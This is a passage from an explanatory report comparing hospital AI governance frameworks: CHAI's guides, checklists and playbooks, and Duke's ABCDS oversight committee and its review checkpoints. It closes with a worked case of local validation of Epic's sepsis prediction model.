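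The final part proposes new institutions, including independent laboratories to evaluate tools and a public registry of AI tools modelled on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials. CHAI also argued that hospitals would need to see a tool's value before taking on the work of governing it.

About a page of the blueprint deals with the hospital as an organisation. CHAI found three common themes in earlier frameworks: keeping an inventory of AI tools, deciding which rules apply to which kinds of tool, and settling who is responsible for overseeing the tools. It added that health systems should have to meet some minimum level of capability. The page gives little detail, but its themes are central to the playbooks CHAI published three years later.

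### The 2024 guide

CHAI set up five workgroups in April 2023 to write the missing instructions. They met weekly for about a year, and the Coalition for Health AI's *Assurance Standards Guide* (2024) was ready for public comment on 26 June 2024. The guide reduced the seven elements to five principles. It combined explainability with transparency and accountability, combined privacy with security, and moved reliability from usefulness to safety. The other two principles were usefulness, which now had usability and efficacy in its title, and fairness and equity.

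The guide divides a tool's life into six stages, in order: define the problem and plan, design the system, engineer the solution, assess it, pilot it, and deploy and monitor it. Each stage has its own recommendations under the five principles. Six example cases show how the advice varies, including a tool that predicts asthma attacks in children, one that uses insurance claims to select patients for extra support, and one that uses genetic markers to guide cancer care.

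Each CHAI workgroup reviewed existing guidance and drafted a list of considerations for the guide. CHAI then surveyed its wider membership and discussed the results at a meeting. This was a version of the Delphi method, which uses repeated rounds of rating and discussion to bring a group towards agreement. An item went into the guide if at least half the respondents rated it "extremely important", or if the second round of discussion gave it that rating.

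This is a reasonable way to find out what a field cares about, but it doesn't test whether a practice works. An item could qualify based on members' opinions alone, even if nearly half of them rated it lower and there was no evidence that it had ever helped a patient. HAIP's interviews have the same limitation.

In the guide's opening note, CHAI acknowledges three gaps that it hoped to fill in later editions. The guide did not say clearly who should do what at each stage, separate tools that a hospital builds from those it buys, or show which recommendations the law already required. The second gap matters most to ordinary hospitals, which buy more tools than they build. A hospital that buys a finished product starts at the fourth stage and has to work out for itself which questions from the earlier stages to ask the vendor.

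### How the checklists work

The Coalition for Health AI's *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024), a companion to the guide, turns the guide's recommendations into yes/no questions and divides them among four checkpoints. The planning checkpoint comes at the end of planning, checkpoint 1 before a small pilot, checkpoint 2 between the pilot and full deployment, and checkpoint 3 after full deployment. The hospital repeats checkpoint 3 at intervals for as long as it uses the tool.

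A Reporter and a Reviewer do most of the work at each checkpoint. The Reporter collects evidence from specialists such as data engineers, clinicians and lawyers, writes a short explanation for each criterion and records where the supporting document is. The Reviewer then reads the evidence, marks each criterion as met, partly met, not met or not applicable, and summarises the findings. The Reviewer can be an executive in the same organisation, though CHAI prefers hospitals to also seek an independent outside review. In one of CHAI's examples, a chief quality officer reports on a model that predicts complications after surgery, and the vice-president of quality decides whether it goes to a pilot.

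Before answering the questions, the Reporter has to record the tool's clinical risk, as judged by a licensed clinician. The risk scale comes from an international forum of device regulators and runs from I, the lowest, to IV. A tool's class depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the output influences the decision. Because sepsis is a critical condition, a sepsis alert would be class III if it drove treatment and class II if it only informed the clinician.

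The Reporter also assesses eight kinds of impact on the population, including access to care, cost, privacy and trust, and records how large each would be, how many people it would affect and whether it would be good or bad. These answers give the Reviewer context, but they do not shorten the list of questions for a low-risk tool.

### What the checklists ask

The planning list has 79 criteria. Some address a complaint from HAIP's interviewees, that products were bought without a clear purpose: "In its intended use, will the AI solution directly target the stated problem?" Others concern patients: "Can the patient opt out of the AI solution's use in their care?" Several would help a buyer in negotiations. They cover whether the vendor will share performance figures for different patient groups and let a third party test for bias.

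The planning list also applies the same criteria to tools a hospital builds and tools it buys, though not every criterion fits both. One reads, "Has the clinical validation success rate been measured against medical criteria?" A hospital can ask a vendor this about a finished product, but a hospital still planning its own model has nothing to validate yet.

The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) lists 178 criteria for checkpoint one, before the pilot, by far the most for any checkpoint. Some are basic, such as "Is there a well-defined target population for the model?" Others would catch faults that are easy to miss. One begins, "Will all the inputs necessary for model predictions be readily available during deployment", and gives the example of diagnosis codes that staff add only after a patient has left hospital. A model trained on past records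 could rely on such codes and appear accurate, then fail on the ward because the codes would not exist yet. Another criterion calls for evidence that a simpler method, such as a fixed rule, would not do as well.

The Coalition for Health AI (2024) lists 56 criteria for checkpoint two, which follows the pilot and covers what happened in practice. One begins, "Is the AI model superior to the standard of care". Another begins, "Is it possible to measure automation bias", and includes a suggestion to check whether users can detect incorrect output. The hospital also has to consider whether its pilot site represented all the patients the tool will eventually cover, because a tool could pass every other test on one well-staffed ward and still perform differently in the rest of the hospital.

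The last list has 60 criteria and covers tools in full use. Some criteria concern behaviour that a model's accuracy figures would not show. The Coalition for Health AI (2024) asks, "Are there indications that users are disregarding the AI solution in their workflow?" It also asks about workarounds, and about users who rely on the tool's output and ignore everything else they know about the patient. Other criteria cover whether the hospital has defined and justified the amount of drift that should cause concern, and whether performance differs between rural and urban sites.

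### What the answers can settle

CHAI designed the checklists to show a tool's benefits and risks so that people could make an informed decision, not as a pass-fail test. It did not expect every practice to be feasible yet. The answers also can't be added up into a score. A hospital's board would learn very little from a figure such as "90% yes", because "yes" is a good answer for most criteria but not for the one about users who disregard the tool.

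Some questions also leave the hardest judgement to the hospital. One criterion at checkpoint one is whether the model's results are "deemed acceptable according to both external and internal standards", but the checklist does not supply those standards. Others are hard to answer with a single word, such as a criterion on legal and ethical matters that contains five separate questions, on subjects ranging from product recalls to existing lawsuits.

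CHAI's worked example shows how much depends on the Reviewer. In a fictional entry about an asthma tool, the Reporter writes that emergency admissions have fallen overall but that Black patients have more admissions after discharge than others at the same risk threshold. The criterion is whether the hospital will compare outcomes across groups. Strictly, the hospital meets it because it has made the comparison, even though it found a disparity. The Reviewer sensibly marks the criterion "partial" and asks which threshold the team chose and why. But another Reviewer could mark it as met, and nothing in the criterion would stop the tool from proceeding.

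The length of the lists is also a problem, since together they contain 373 criteria. Applying them all to the 52 models that Duke reported managing in 2022 would require 19,396 answers, and more if the last checkpoint were repeated. Many answers would be the same for every model. For instance, whether a hospital has a standard definition of an adverse event does not depend on which tool it is reviewing. A hospital could save much of this effort by answering such questions once for the whole organisation.

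Small clinics may not have the specialists to supply the evidence. CHAI suggested that they look for vendors who already follow the practices and are open about their methods, or hire outside experts. A clinic could learn from such a vendor how the vendor built and tested a model, but not whether the clinic's own staff are ignoring the alerts.

### New names in 2025

CHAI reissued both documents in 2025 under new names. The Assurance Standards Guide became the Responsible AI Guide, and the Assurance Reporting Checklist became the Responsible AI Checklist. The new versions still carry the draft number 0.3 and the date 26 June 2024. The guide's version table still lists the final edition as "TBD".

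The structure stayed the same, but the vocabulary changed. In the reissued guide, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) mostly replaced "standards" with "guidance" or "best practices". It also changed "fairness and equity" to "fairness", and a warning about "inequitable" outcomes to one about "unbalanced" outcomes. The first checklist measured a tool against CHAI's "standards for trustworthy AI", while the second measured it against CHAI's "content for trustworthy AI". In the checklist's worked example, the hospital now compares outcomes for "impartiality" instead of "equity".

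The same year, federal officials publicly attacked CHAI, arguing that it would stifle health technology start-ups and worsen patient outcomes, as Healthcare Dive recalled in 2026. The criticism may have influenced the new wording, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

The practical effect on a hospital is small, because neither version had legal force and the questions still cover much the same topics. The change from "standards" to "guidance" does affect what a hospital can claim, because "following guidance" is a much looser description than meeting a standard, which an organisation can fail. The form also has a useful new column in which reporters can mark a criterion as not applicable or impossible to complete, and explain why. A clinic can use it to record that it lacks the data for a fairness test, which is more informative than a bare "no".

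### The model card and registry

The blueprint suggested model cards as a kind of nutrition label for AI, with the information adjusted to the reader's technical knowledge. CHAI later produced a template, the Applied Model Card, which records a model's intended use and possible risks. It also opened an online registry where health care companies can find completed cards. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a July presentation to community health centres, advised them to encourage their vendors to submit cards.

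This scheme is more modest than the one in the blueprint, which described patients looking up the tools in use at their own hospital. It also described clinicians checking whether an algorithm was likely to work for a particular patient, and ideally downloading it and running it on that patient's data. A card gives the buyer a consistent summary to start from, but it does not establish whether a tool works for a particular patient.

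The cards have become more important since ONC repealed its requirement that developers supply similar information. But submission to the registry is voluntary, so a vendor with poor results can stay out of it. A hospital should ask questions when a card is missing and check the claims on any completed card against its own patients' data.

### From the tool to the organisation

Two of CHAI's later publications were mainly about hospitals. In 2025 it issued guidance on responsible AI with the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. Jonathan Perlin, the Joint Commission's chief executive, said their joint work was meant to make sure that health care organisations are prepared to use AI safely. Because hospitals already deal with the Joint Commission over accreditation, the partnership gave CHAI a way to reach them that its own checklists lacked.

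The governance playbooks followed on 27 May 2026. According to the Coalition for Health AI (2026), more than 150 people and over 100 health care organisations helped develop them, including academic centres, regional hospitals and community health centres. The playbooks set out baseline controls, the basic arrangements an organisation should have in place before and while it uses AI. CHAI also intends them to help hospitals prepare for a voluntary certification from the Joint Commission.

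There are eight playbooks, one for each of what CHAI calls the critical elements of responsible AI use. The table gives examples of what each covers and some of the first steps CHAI recommended to the community health centres.

| Element | Examples of what it covers | Suggested first steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Permitted and prohibited uses; dates for review | List the AI tools in use; name an owner for the policy |
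| Organisational structures | Oversight committee; route for proposing new tools | Appoint a lead; form a committee from several departments |
| Organisational resources | Budget, staff and technology | Include governance in the budget; explore services shared with other organisations |
| Responsible AI lifecycle management and use | Approval, monitoring, incidents and withdrawal | Write a checklist for use before deployment; set criteria for withdrawing a tool |
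| Risk and impact assessments | Patient safety, bias, privacy and security | Start with high-risk uses; check for bias on the organisation's own patients |
| Responsible data management and use | Consent, data quality and removal of identifying details | Find out which patient data each tool uses; update agreements with vendors |
| Third-party management | Checks on vendors; contract terms; rights to audit and to leave | Add AI terms to contracts; review vendors every year |
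| Education, training and feedback | Staff training; information for patients; reporting of concerns | Survey staff to find gaps; open a channel for concerns |

The playbooks emphasise the organisation more than the checklists did, although the checklists included some questions about it and two of the playbooks still deal largely with individual tools. A committee using the checklists starts with one tool, such as a sepsis alert, and gathers evidence about it, while a committee using the playbooks starts by finding out how many AI tools the hospital has, who approved them and who would act if one failed. A hospital that had carefully reviewed one alert could still have a dozen others that nobody had reviewed, and an inventory would identify them.

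This brings CHAI closer to the "govern" function in NIST's framework, which the blueprint had mentioned only briefly. NIST warns that without policies, risk management can vary with the judgement of whoever does it and can even make risks worse. It advises organisations to define their terms and to connect AI governance to the controls they already have. Hospitals seem to need this guidance. In a 2026 survey of physicians by Doximity, a professional network, only 8% said their organisation's process for AI decisions was clear and that they understood its policies, according to Healthcare Dive.

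The playbooks also include practical material, such as sample contract terms from the health systems Mercy and Kaiser Permanente. These should help a small clinic more than another list of questions would, because the clinic can adapt wording that a larger buyer has already used. CHAI calls training on the particular tool a "must have" and general AI literacy for all staff "nice to have", so a clinic with one afternoon for training should use it to teach staff how to respond to the sepsis alert rather than how machine learning works.

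A newer risk tool replaces the checklists' two questions about clinical risk with a longer assessment. It rates a product's risk as low, medium or high on eleven factors that affect patient safety and eight more that concern data and technology. The safety factors include how close the product is to patient care, whether an expert reviews the output before anyone acts, and how much time staff would have to correct a mistake. A sepsis alert would rate as high risk for closeness to patient care, but as low risk for human review if a nurse or doctor always checked the patient before treatment.

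Another factor is the hospital's access to information about the training data. If a vendor shares nothing, the product rates as high risk on that factor, even if it has never harmed anyone. This is a sound way to handle missing evidence because it gives vendors a reason to disclose what they know and stops hospitals from taking a vendor's silence as a sign that the product is safe.

CHAI expects each organisation to interpret the controls in its own context, even though the word "baseline" suggests a fixed minimum. The playbooks therefore have the same weakness as HAIP's eight decision points. A hospital can have a policy, a committee and an annual review of vendors, and still accept a vendor's figures without testing them.

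## Duke's ABCDS committee and its checkpoints

CHAI's playbooks advise hospitals to form an oversight committee and list their AI tools. Duke Health has done both since 2021. It also expects project teams to get the committee's approval before their tools are used in patient care, a step that HAIP and CHAI have no power to require.

Before ABCDS Oversight, Duke relied on project teams to check their own work. In an undated interview published by Duke University, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, who directs ABCDS Oversight, said Duke had not known how many tools it had. Data scientists in many departments built tools, and others came from outside developers or joint projects. The committee's founders wanted to review these tools much as regulators review medical devices, with checks at set points during development and deployment. The health system's chancellor and the dean of the medical school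 supported the plan, and the committee began work in January 2021.

### Who sits on the committee

The committee spans Duke's School of Medicine, which does research and teaching, and the Duke University Health System, which runs the hospitals. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists one co-chair from each: Michael Pencina, as the school's vice dean for data science, and Eric Poon, the health system's chief health information officer. The leadership may have changed since. A 2026 Duke Health announcement described Poon as the committee's chair, and Duke Today's *How Duke Is Organizing AI Efforts Across the Institution* (2026) names Christopher Lindsell as the school's vice dean for data science and AI.

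Three subcommittees do the specialised work. The regulatory subcommittee's leaders are Duke's head of regulatory affairs, a university lawyer and the director of the health system's institutional review board. The evaluation subcommittee's leaders are a biostatistician and a gynaecologist who directs data science for women's health. Two doctors with senior posts in medical informatics lead the implementation and monitoring subcommittee. The main committee also includes a health equity scholar and members from nursing, surgery and innovation.

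This is close to the mix of clinical, technical and operational staff that HAIP's interviewees wanted, but the list includes no patient representative and nobody whose stated job is in finance. Other health systems have also struggled to involve patients, according to *AI Governance in Health Systems* (Parker, Economou and Silcox, 2024), which drew on a working group of six health systems and interviews with others. Many wanted patients to have a say but had legal and practical difficulties in letting non-employees see a full review. Some brought in ethics specialists instead. Duke Health says its programme has an AI ethics and evaluation specialist on staff.

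Every listed committee member works for Duke, and some develop prediction models or promote innovation as part of their jobs. A hospital that copies this arrangement should have members step aside when the committee reviews their own work.

### What teams have to register

Teams must register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care at Duke Health, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The notice lists no exemptions and divides these algorithms into three types. Data-driven models use statistics or machine learning to find relationships in data. Clinical consensus models are formulas or rules that experts have agreed on or drawn from the literature. Standard-of-care models are supported by medical evidence, medical societies or clinical guidelines.

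A sepsis alert could be any of the three. Duke's data scientists might train one on past patients, its doctors might agree on a rule, or the hospital might program a published score into its record system. The last two need no AI, so the registration rule covers more than AI tools. This is sensible because a badly chosen blood pressure limit can cause as many false alarms as a badly trained model.

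The three types are based on how a tool was made, which is only a rough guide to its risk. A machine-learning model that decides which patients get a reminder call may do little harm when it is wrong, while a well-known score with the wrong threshold could delay sepsis treatment. The risk classes in CHAI's checklist would separate these cases better.

Registration also gives each tool a named business or clinical owner, who is responsible for its design and testing. Staff can report problems to the owner or directly to the ABCDS team, which can record a new owner if the current one leaves Duke. Economou-Zavlanos said the owner is also supposed to champion the tool so that clinicians adopt it. Because the owner has to both test and promote the tool, other people have good reason to review the test results.

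### The five principles

Early reviews needed common criteria, so Duke wrote an Implementation Guide to make local oversight objective. The guide, described in *Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and fair development* (Economou-Zavlanos, Bessias and colleagues, 2024), turns five principles into criteria and lists the evidence that supports each one.

The first principle is clinical value and safety. For a sepsis alert, this would concern whether patients get treatment sooner and what happens when the alert is wrong. Fairness and equity would concern whether the alert misses more cases in some groups than in others. An alert that nurses ignore would do badly on usability and adoption. Transparency and accountability cover what users can find out about the tool and who is responsible for it. The fifth principle, regulatory compliance, includes whether the FDA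 would treat the software as a medical device.

Duke's five principles mostly overlap with CHAI's five, which is unsurprising because many people worked on both. The main difference is that CHAI has a principle for privacy and security where Duke has one for regulatory compliance. A hospital using Duke's principles would need to make sure another office checks how a vendor stores and protects patients' data.

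The 2024 paper illustrates the guide with four technologies that Duke had evaluated, each at a different phase of its lifecycle. Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues conclude that following the guide can lead to safer, more effective and fairer algorithms. The examples can show how reviewers apply the criteria, but they can't establish that review improved the tools without a comparison with similar tools that weren't reviewed.

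Economou-Zavlanos also said in the interview that the committee had sometimes questioned whether a model needed social or demographic information about patients. In one project, the ABCDS team helped the developers test whether taking out a demographic variable changed the model's performance. According to the director, this removed a bias against a particular group before the algorithm reached the clinic.

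The review was useful, but removing a variable does not always remove the bias. Michael Cary, a nursing professor who sits on the committee, gives an example in Hujber's *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, an undated feature from Duke's fundraising campaign. Some algorithms used past health care spending to measure how ill people were. Groups with poor access to care had lower spending, so the algorithms could underestimate their needs. Such a model could disadvantage a group without containing any variable that identifies it. Reviewers therefore need to see results for each group as well as the list of inputs.

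### Four phases and the Fast Track forms

ABCDS Oversight divides a tool's life into model development, silent evaluation, effectiveness evaluation and general deployment, with checkpoints between them. During development, the team tests the model on past patients. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, notes that this testing must measure clinical performance as well as include the usual model validation. The team then runs the tool silently on live data. In the effectiveness evaluation, clinicians use the tool and the team measures whether it helps. In general deployment, it becomes part of routine care, and reviews continue as long as it is in use.

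Duke has published draft forms, dated May 2024, that show what evidence a team might bring to a "Fast Track" review. They cover the Impact Potential, Real-World Readiness and Sustained Impact checkpoints. A 2026 news list from Duke Health includes a staff webinar on updates to ABCDS policy and practice, so Duke may have revised the forms.

The forms don't specify which tools qualify for the fast track. They have separate entries for algorithms from outside Duke, FDA-cleared products, consensus rules and statistical models, so none of these features seems to rule a tool out. Teams on the fast track still provide results from past patients, then results from live data, and later a monitoring report. The name implies that other tools get a fuller review, presumably with more evidence or closer questioning. A hospital that borrowed the forms would have to decide which tools qualify, and CHAI's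 risk classes would be a reasonable place to start.

Each form lists Duke's principles in one column and "potential supportive evidence" in the other. The word "potential" gives reviewers some freedom, and the forms set no minimum for accuracy or fairness. Every form begins with a short summary in which the team recommends whether to proceed and weighs the tool's risks against its benefits. The team has to consider false positives, false negatives and "hallucinations" (false statements that text-generating AI can produce), so Duke evidently had generative tools in mind as well as risk scores.

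### The Impact Potential checkpoint

At the first of the three checkpoints, a team shows that its tool is promising enough to take further. Suppose a Duke department wants a new sepsis alert. Duke Health's *Impact Potential Checkpoint* (2024) suggests that the team submit the methods and results of a test on past patients' data, with conclusions about clinical value, safety and fairness. Clinicians would also check the alert against the records of a small, representative group of patients.

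Before doing either, the team has to define the "baseline truth", meaning what it will count as a real case. This is hard for sepsis because a definition based on the diagnosis that doctors recorded will pick out different patients from one based on laboratory results and treatment. The same alert can look good under one definition and poor under the other. If the team states its definition early, reviewers can object before the results come in.

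The team also describes how it will measure the alert's effect on outcomes or care, under the label "net benefit". Statisticians often calculate net benefit by subtracting false alerts from true ones, with each false alert given a smaller weight to reflect the harm it does. In the earlier example of a sepsis alert in two hospitals, suppose staff would accept four false alerts to get one true one. In the hospital with 100 sepsis cases per 1,000 patients, the alert produces 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, so its net benefit is 80 − 90/4, or 57.5. In the hospital with 20 cases, it produces 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, so its net benefit is 16 − 98/4, or −8.5. By this measure, the second hospital would be better off without the alert. If its staff would accept nine false alerts for each true one, however, the net benefit would rise to about 5.

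The result therefore depends on both the model and a judgement about workload and harm. The form suits this well because teams use it to justify their local decision thresholds and list what clinicians will do in response to each output.

Those items appear under regulatory compliance, along with screenshots and a diagram of who does what in the new workflow, because a tool's legal status depends partly on how clinicians use it. For example, a redesign that hid the reasons for an alert could legally make the tool a medical device.

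For an algorithm from outside Duke, the form suggests published evidence of its validity and a plan for testing it locally. FDA-cleared products still need review, and for these the form lists proof of clearance, results from other sites and details of the data the product uses.

The form requires less detail about how some models work. For a consensus rule, the team provides the full specification, including every input and its weight. For a statistical model, it can provide a vendor's brief or other high-level documentation where applicable. Vendors may refuse to reveal more, and a complete list of a large model's weights would mean little to most reviewers. But this leaves the committee with the least information about the tools that are hardest to understand, so it has to rely more on test results for them. Economou-Zavlanos acknowledged in the interview that some tools reached the committee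 without enough transparency, and that some teams were unsure what they had to disclose.

### The Real-World Readiness checkpoint

By the next checkpoint, the team has results from live data. Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024) covers what these results show about safety, efficacy and fairness, as well as the flow and quality of the data and how much is missing. It also calls for an updated risk analysis. For the sepsis alert, the team might find that a laboratory result arrives two hours later in the live system than the old records indicated. The alert would then be less useful than it had seemed, even if the model had not changed.

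The team must also have a post-launch plan that covers the measures it will follow and why it chose them, the quality of incoming data, how widely staff use the tool, and how often to check all this. The plan includes criteria for updating the tool or retiring it, which Duke calls "sunsetting." HAIP's interviewees had little experience of retiring models, and a team that has just built one is unlikely to raise the subject unprompted.

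The team also submits a plan for training users and a fact sheet with instructions for them. If Duke built the algorithm and intends others to use it, the team includes any final plans or agreements for commercialising it. Reviewers can see from these documents that Duke may earn money from a tool they are about to judge, although the form lists them as a regulatory matter, not a conflict of interest.

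According to the forms for this checkpoint and the previous one, the committee may require a protocol approved by the institutional review board before clinical use. The board's director helps lead the regulatory subcommittee, so the committee has someone who can recognise when a project needs that approval.

The move from a limited trial to general deployment is less clear. In the four-phase scheme, the effectiveness evaluation comes between silent testing and routine use, but none of the three Fast Track forms specifically covers its results. A tool on this route might go from the Real-World Readiness review into routine care with no further review until the Sustained Impact checkpoint. That could be acceptable for a minor change to an established score, but it would be a poor idea for a new sepsis alert, because silent testing cannot show whether nurses respond to the alert or whether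 patients benefit when they do.

### The Sustained Impact checkpoint

The paperwork is much shorter once the tool is in use. Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) lists a current monitoring report, which covers performance, clinical impact and adoption, and a brief summary of how the tool performed when clinicians checked it against a small group of patient records. The team updates its monitoring plan if necessary.

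It also updates the registration and records any change that might affect the tool's regulatory status. The examples on the form include new inputs, a different interface, a different threshold and a change in the decisions the tool supports. A department could make some of these changes without regarding them as a new version of the software. For instance, if it lowered the sepsis alert's threshold, the model would be the same but nurses would receive more alerts, and more of them would probably be wrong.

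The form sets no interval between reviews. Teams recommend how often to review their tool at the previous checkpoint, which lets Duke watch a risky tool more closely than a simple calculator. The committee therefore has to notice when a team proposes reviews that are too infrequent.

### What the committee can decide

An oversight committee needs authority as well as evidence. Parker and colleagues found three arrangements among the health systems they studied. Some let the person who pays for a tool make the final decision, informed by the review. Some leave the decision to the reviewers or a larger governance group, and others leave it to executives advised by the reviewers. If a committee can only advise, executives may overrule its objections to a tool they consider important enough, and the committee must then find ways to reduce the risks it has identified.

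Duke seems closest to the arrangement in which the reviewers decide. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* describes ABCDS Oversight as the group that reviews, approves and manages predictive models for patient care. In Hujber's article, Economou-Zavlanos says that when a tool's benefits are unclear or its risks outweigh them, "we do not move forward". By this account, the committee can stop a tool because its team has not shown that it is worth using, without having to prove that it is dangerous.

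Besides approving or refusing a tool, the committee can question an input, as it did with the demographic variables, or require approval from the review board. The ABCDS team also helps projects directly or connects them with experts, particularly when a tool does not fit the way clinicians work. Economou-Zavlanos wanted the process to be collaborative and worried that teams would see it as a burden. A team that expects help is more likely to register its tool and admit to problems. But reviewers who have spent months improving a project may find it harder to turn down.

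*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a 2026 review, calls the checkpoints "regulatory stop points". They work like a regulator's decisions inside Duke, but their authority comes from the health system's leaders, not the law.

Other designs leave less to the reviewers' judgement. *AEGIS* (2026) presents a system that compares a model's results with fixed thresholds, then approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. In tests on successive versions of a sepsis model, one version received conditional approval because of drift between sites, and another went to clinical review because its performance had fallen from a fixed reference level. The paper contrasts this with Duke's reliance on committee review and periodic checks by people. The comparison comes from the developers of the competing system, but the difference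 is real. Under fixed thresholds, two models with the same results get the same decision, whereas two committees might disagree about them. However, someone still has to choose the thresholds, and a committee can consider things they leave out, such as a ward with too few nurses to answer the alerts.

### How many tools Duke oversees

Duke was managing 52 models when Bedoya and colleagues described the framework in 2022. In the undated interview, Economou-Zavlanos put the number at about 60 tools, about 40 of them registered. This is probably the later count, but the 2026 review still used 52. The number in use today could be quite different, especially since Duke has begun to study AI that drafts clinical notes and replies to patients.

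The gap between 60 and 40 means that about a third of the tools the ABCDS team knew of had not completed the first step, and there may have been others it did not know about. Parker and colleagues found that health systems had trouble noticing when a vendor added AI to software they already owned. Some asked their IT and purchasing offices to look out for new tools, which should catch more than a rule that relies on each team to report its own tools.

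None of these accounts gives the length of a review or the number of tools the committee has refused, sent back or withdrawn. The number of refusals alone would be hard to interpret, because a committee that refuses very few tools may be too lenient, or it may have persuaded teams to fix or drop weak ones early. Figures for each checkpoint, with the reasons for each decision, would help distinguish these cases. They would also be useful to other hospitals considering Duke's method. Avanade (2025), a technology company that works with Microsoft's products, has developed a governance platform with Duke Health based on this method.

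## Testing a tool before clinicians use it

Before any patient's care depends on a tool, hospitals can test it on old records, run it silently on new ones, compare the results for different groups of patients, try it out with a few staff and then decide whether to go ahead. HAIP, CHAI and Duke all cover these steps, but only Duke's committee has the power to hold a tool back.

### Required, recommended or only mentioned

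| Step | HAIP | CHAI | Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Recommended | Recommended in the blueprint | Suggested as evidence |
| Silent evaluation | Recommended | Mentioned as work that comes before checkpoint one | A phase of the standard process |
| Results by patient group | Recommended, with attention to underserved patients | Checklist criteria | Suggested as evidence of fairness |
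| Testing with users | Recommended, including a pilot | Checklist criteria, many of them for the end of the pilot | A phase of the standard process, though the Fast Track forms do not specifically cover its results |
| Decision to proceed or stop | Recommended, on the basis of data | The Reviewer records findings and the hospital decides | Required: the committee must approve the tool |

The Coalition for Health AI suggests that buyers use checkpoint one during procurement and require the vendor to supply the evidence. This helps a hospital without data scientists, but the hospital could then fill in much of the form with results from other hospitals.

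HAIP's interviewees gave the most practical account of local testing. Kim and colleagues list three methods the interviewees used on live data: a silent trial, a comparison of the tool's output with patients' charts, and a pilot on some patients. The work could take many months. One operational leader described asking several physicians to judge the same cases, then checking whether the model's output matched their judgments about as often as the physicians agreed with one another. This check is useful when recorded diagnoses may be wrong, but the leader acknowledged that there was no defined threshold for a good result.

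### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model, first released in 2018, is the best-known case of a tool that needed local testing. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on their own hospital's patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The main result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

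Epic's sepsis model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026). The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* put the chance that a patient with an alert had sepsis at 12%. If staff reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

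Epic's figures and Michigan's differed partly because they defined sepsis differently. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified cases from billing codes alone, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model's inputs may also have contributed. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to help.

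Epic disputed the study's conclusions, arguing that the researchers had set a low alert threshold, which would produce more false positives. It also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis.

The argument about the threshold is weak. With a higher threshold, the model would produce fewer false alerts, but it would still miss every patient it had already missed, and probably more. The AUC would not change, because it covers every possible threshold. The Prisma result deserves more attention, since survival matters more than any measure of prediction. But the association could also reflect other improvements in sepsis care at the same time.

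The model also did worse in some places than in others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches Epic's best figure.

### The same figures for 10,000 admissions

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients, 700 of whom have sepsis. If the alert performs as it did at Michigan, it will flag 18% of all patients and 33% of those with sepsis.

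| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 231 | 1,569 | 1,800 |
| No alert | 469 | 7,731 | 8,200 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 231 divided by 1,800, or about 13%. This is slightly above the 12% the university reported because the percentages here are rounded. Staff would assess about eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis.

Among 1,800 patients picked at random, about 126 would have sepsis, so the alert finds 105 more than chance would. An alert raises a patient's estimated risk from 7% to 13%. Without an alert, the estimated risk falls only to 5.7%, which gives a nurse little reassurance.

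Overall accuracy would not show any of this. The model classifies 7,962 of the 10,000 patients correctly, or about 80%, but a tool that never raised an alert would be 93% accurate.

### Where the frameworks would have exposed the problem

Epic's model came out before any of the three frameworks existed, so any account of how they would have affected it is inference. Duke's process should have exposed the problem at the Impact Potential checkpoint. The team would have had to define what counted as a real case of sepsis, which would have raised the question of billing codes, and then report results from past patients. A test on old records would probably have been enough to reveal the low AUC.

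A hospital following HAIP's eight decision points might have had doubts at the second, when it asked whether anyone had validated the model on similar patients. But Epic's published figures looked good, and the hospital might have accepted them. The local tests at the fifth decision point would have made the missed cases obvious, especially if the hospital had followed the advice to look at the false negative rate.

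CHAI's checkpoint one would have revealed the same weakness if the hospital had tested the model itself instead of relying on the vendor's evidence. The fault with antibiotics is harder to catch, because the orders are in the record when the model runs and would therefore meet a criterion about whether inputs will be available. The comparison with standard care at checkpoint two, after the pilot, would be more likely to show that doctors had already recognised many of the patients.

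None of the three frameworks would have required the hospital to stop after finding the problem. HAIP's interviewees proposed performance thresholds but gave no figures, and neither CHAI's checklists nor Duke's published forms set a minimum. A committee using any of them could approve the alert despite seeing a positive predictive value of 13%.

Some committees might have reason to. The net benefit calculation from the Duke example gives −161 for this hospital if staff accept four false alerts for each true one, and about 57 if they accept nine. Each hospital can decide this before the test by writing down how many cases the alert must catch and how many alerts its staff can answer.

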